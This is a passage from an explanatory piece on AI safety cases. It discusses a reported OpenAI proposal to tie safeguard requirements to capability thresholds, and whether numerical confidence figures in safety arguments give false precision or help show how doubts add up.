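OpenAI has since proposed a numerical measure, but of capability rather than trust. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article from December, reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a capability threshold. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The thresholds would determine when a developer has to demonstrate its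 safeguards, but people would still have to judge whether those safeguards were adequate. The proposal leaves open how this would be enforced, and outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published.

### Do numbers give false precision?

Many safety engineers distrust confidence figures because the figures can look more exact than the judgements behind them. In the emergency-braking case, the minimum belief of 0.52 is given to two decimal places, but moving the main risk up or down one level changes it by 0.16, and the manufacturer chooses the baseline. Herd and Burton report that researchers who used Bayesian networks for safety arguments also found it problematic to quantify confidence from subjective judgement alone.

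A trust figure also accounts only for the risks included in the argument. Thezvi worries about listing risks one by one, and doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. If the list omits the failure that eventually happens, a confidence of 0.95 calculated from it is wrong however careful the arithmetic, and may discourage reviewers from looking for other risks.

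Verbal assessments contain the same judgements as numerical ones but make them harder to examine. Two reviewers can agree that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk even if one has a 1% chance of failure in mind and the other 10%. Numbers also make it easier to see how doubts accumulate, which readers can easily miss when each claim is only called "very likely". Suppose a safety case needs five independent sub-claims, and reviewers consider each of them very likely. If that means a probability of 0.98, all five hold with a probability of 0.90, but if it means 0.92, the probability is only 0.66.

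This reply is strongest when reviewers state ranges and test which rating changes the verdict. It justifies using numbers to find the weak points of an argument, but not to set a pass mark for the whole safety case. Testers can check a detector's error rate with thousands of images, but a company releases only a few frontier models. Even after ten releases without a serious failure, treated as independent trials, the failure rate could still be 26%.
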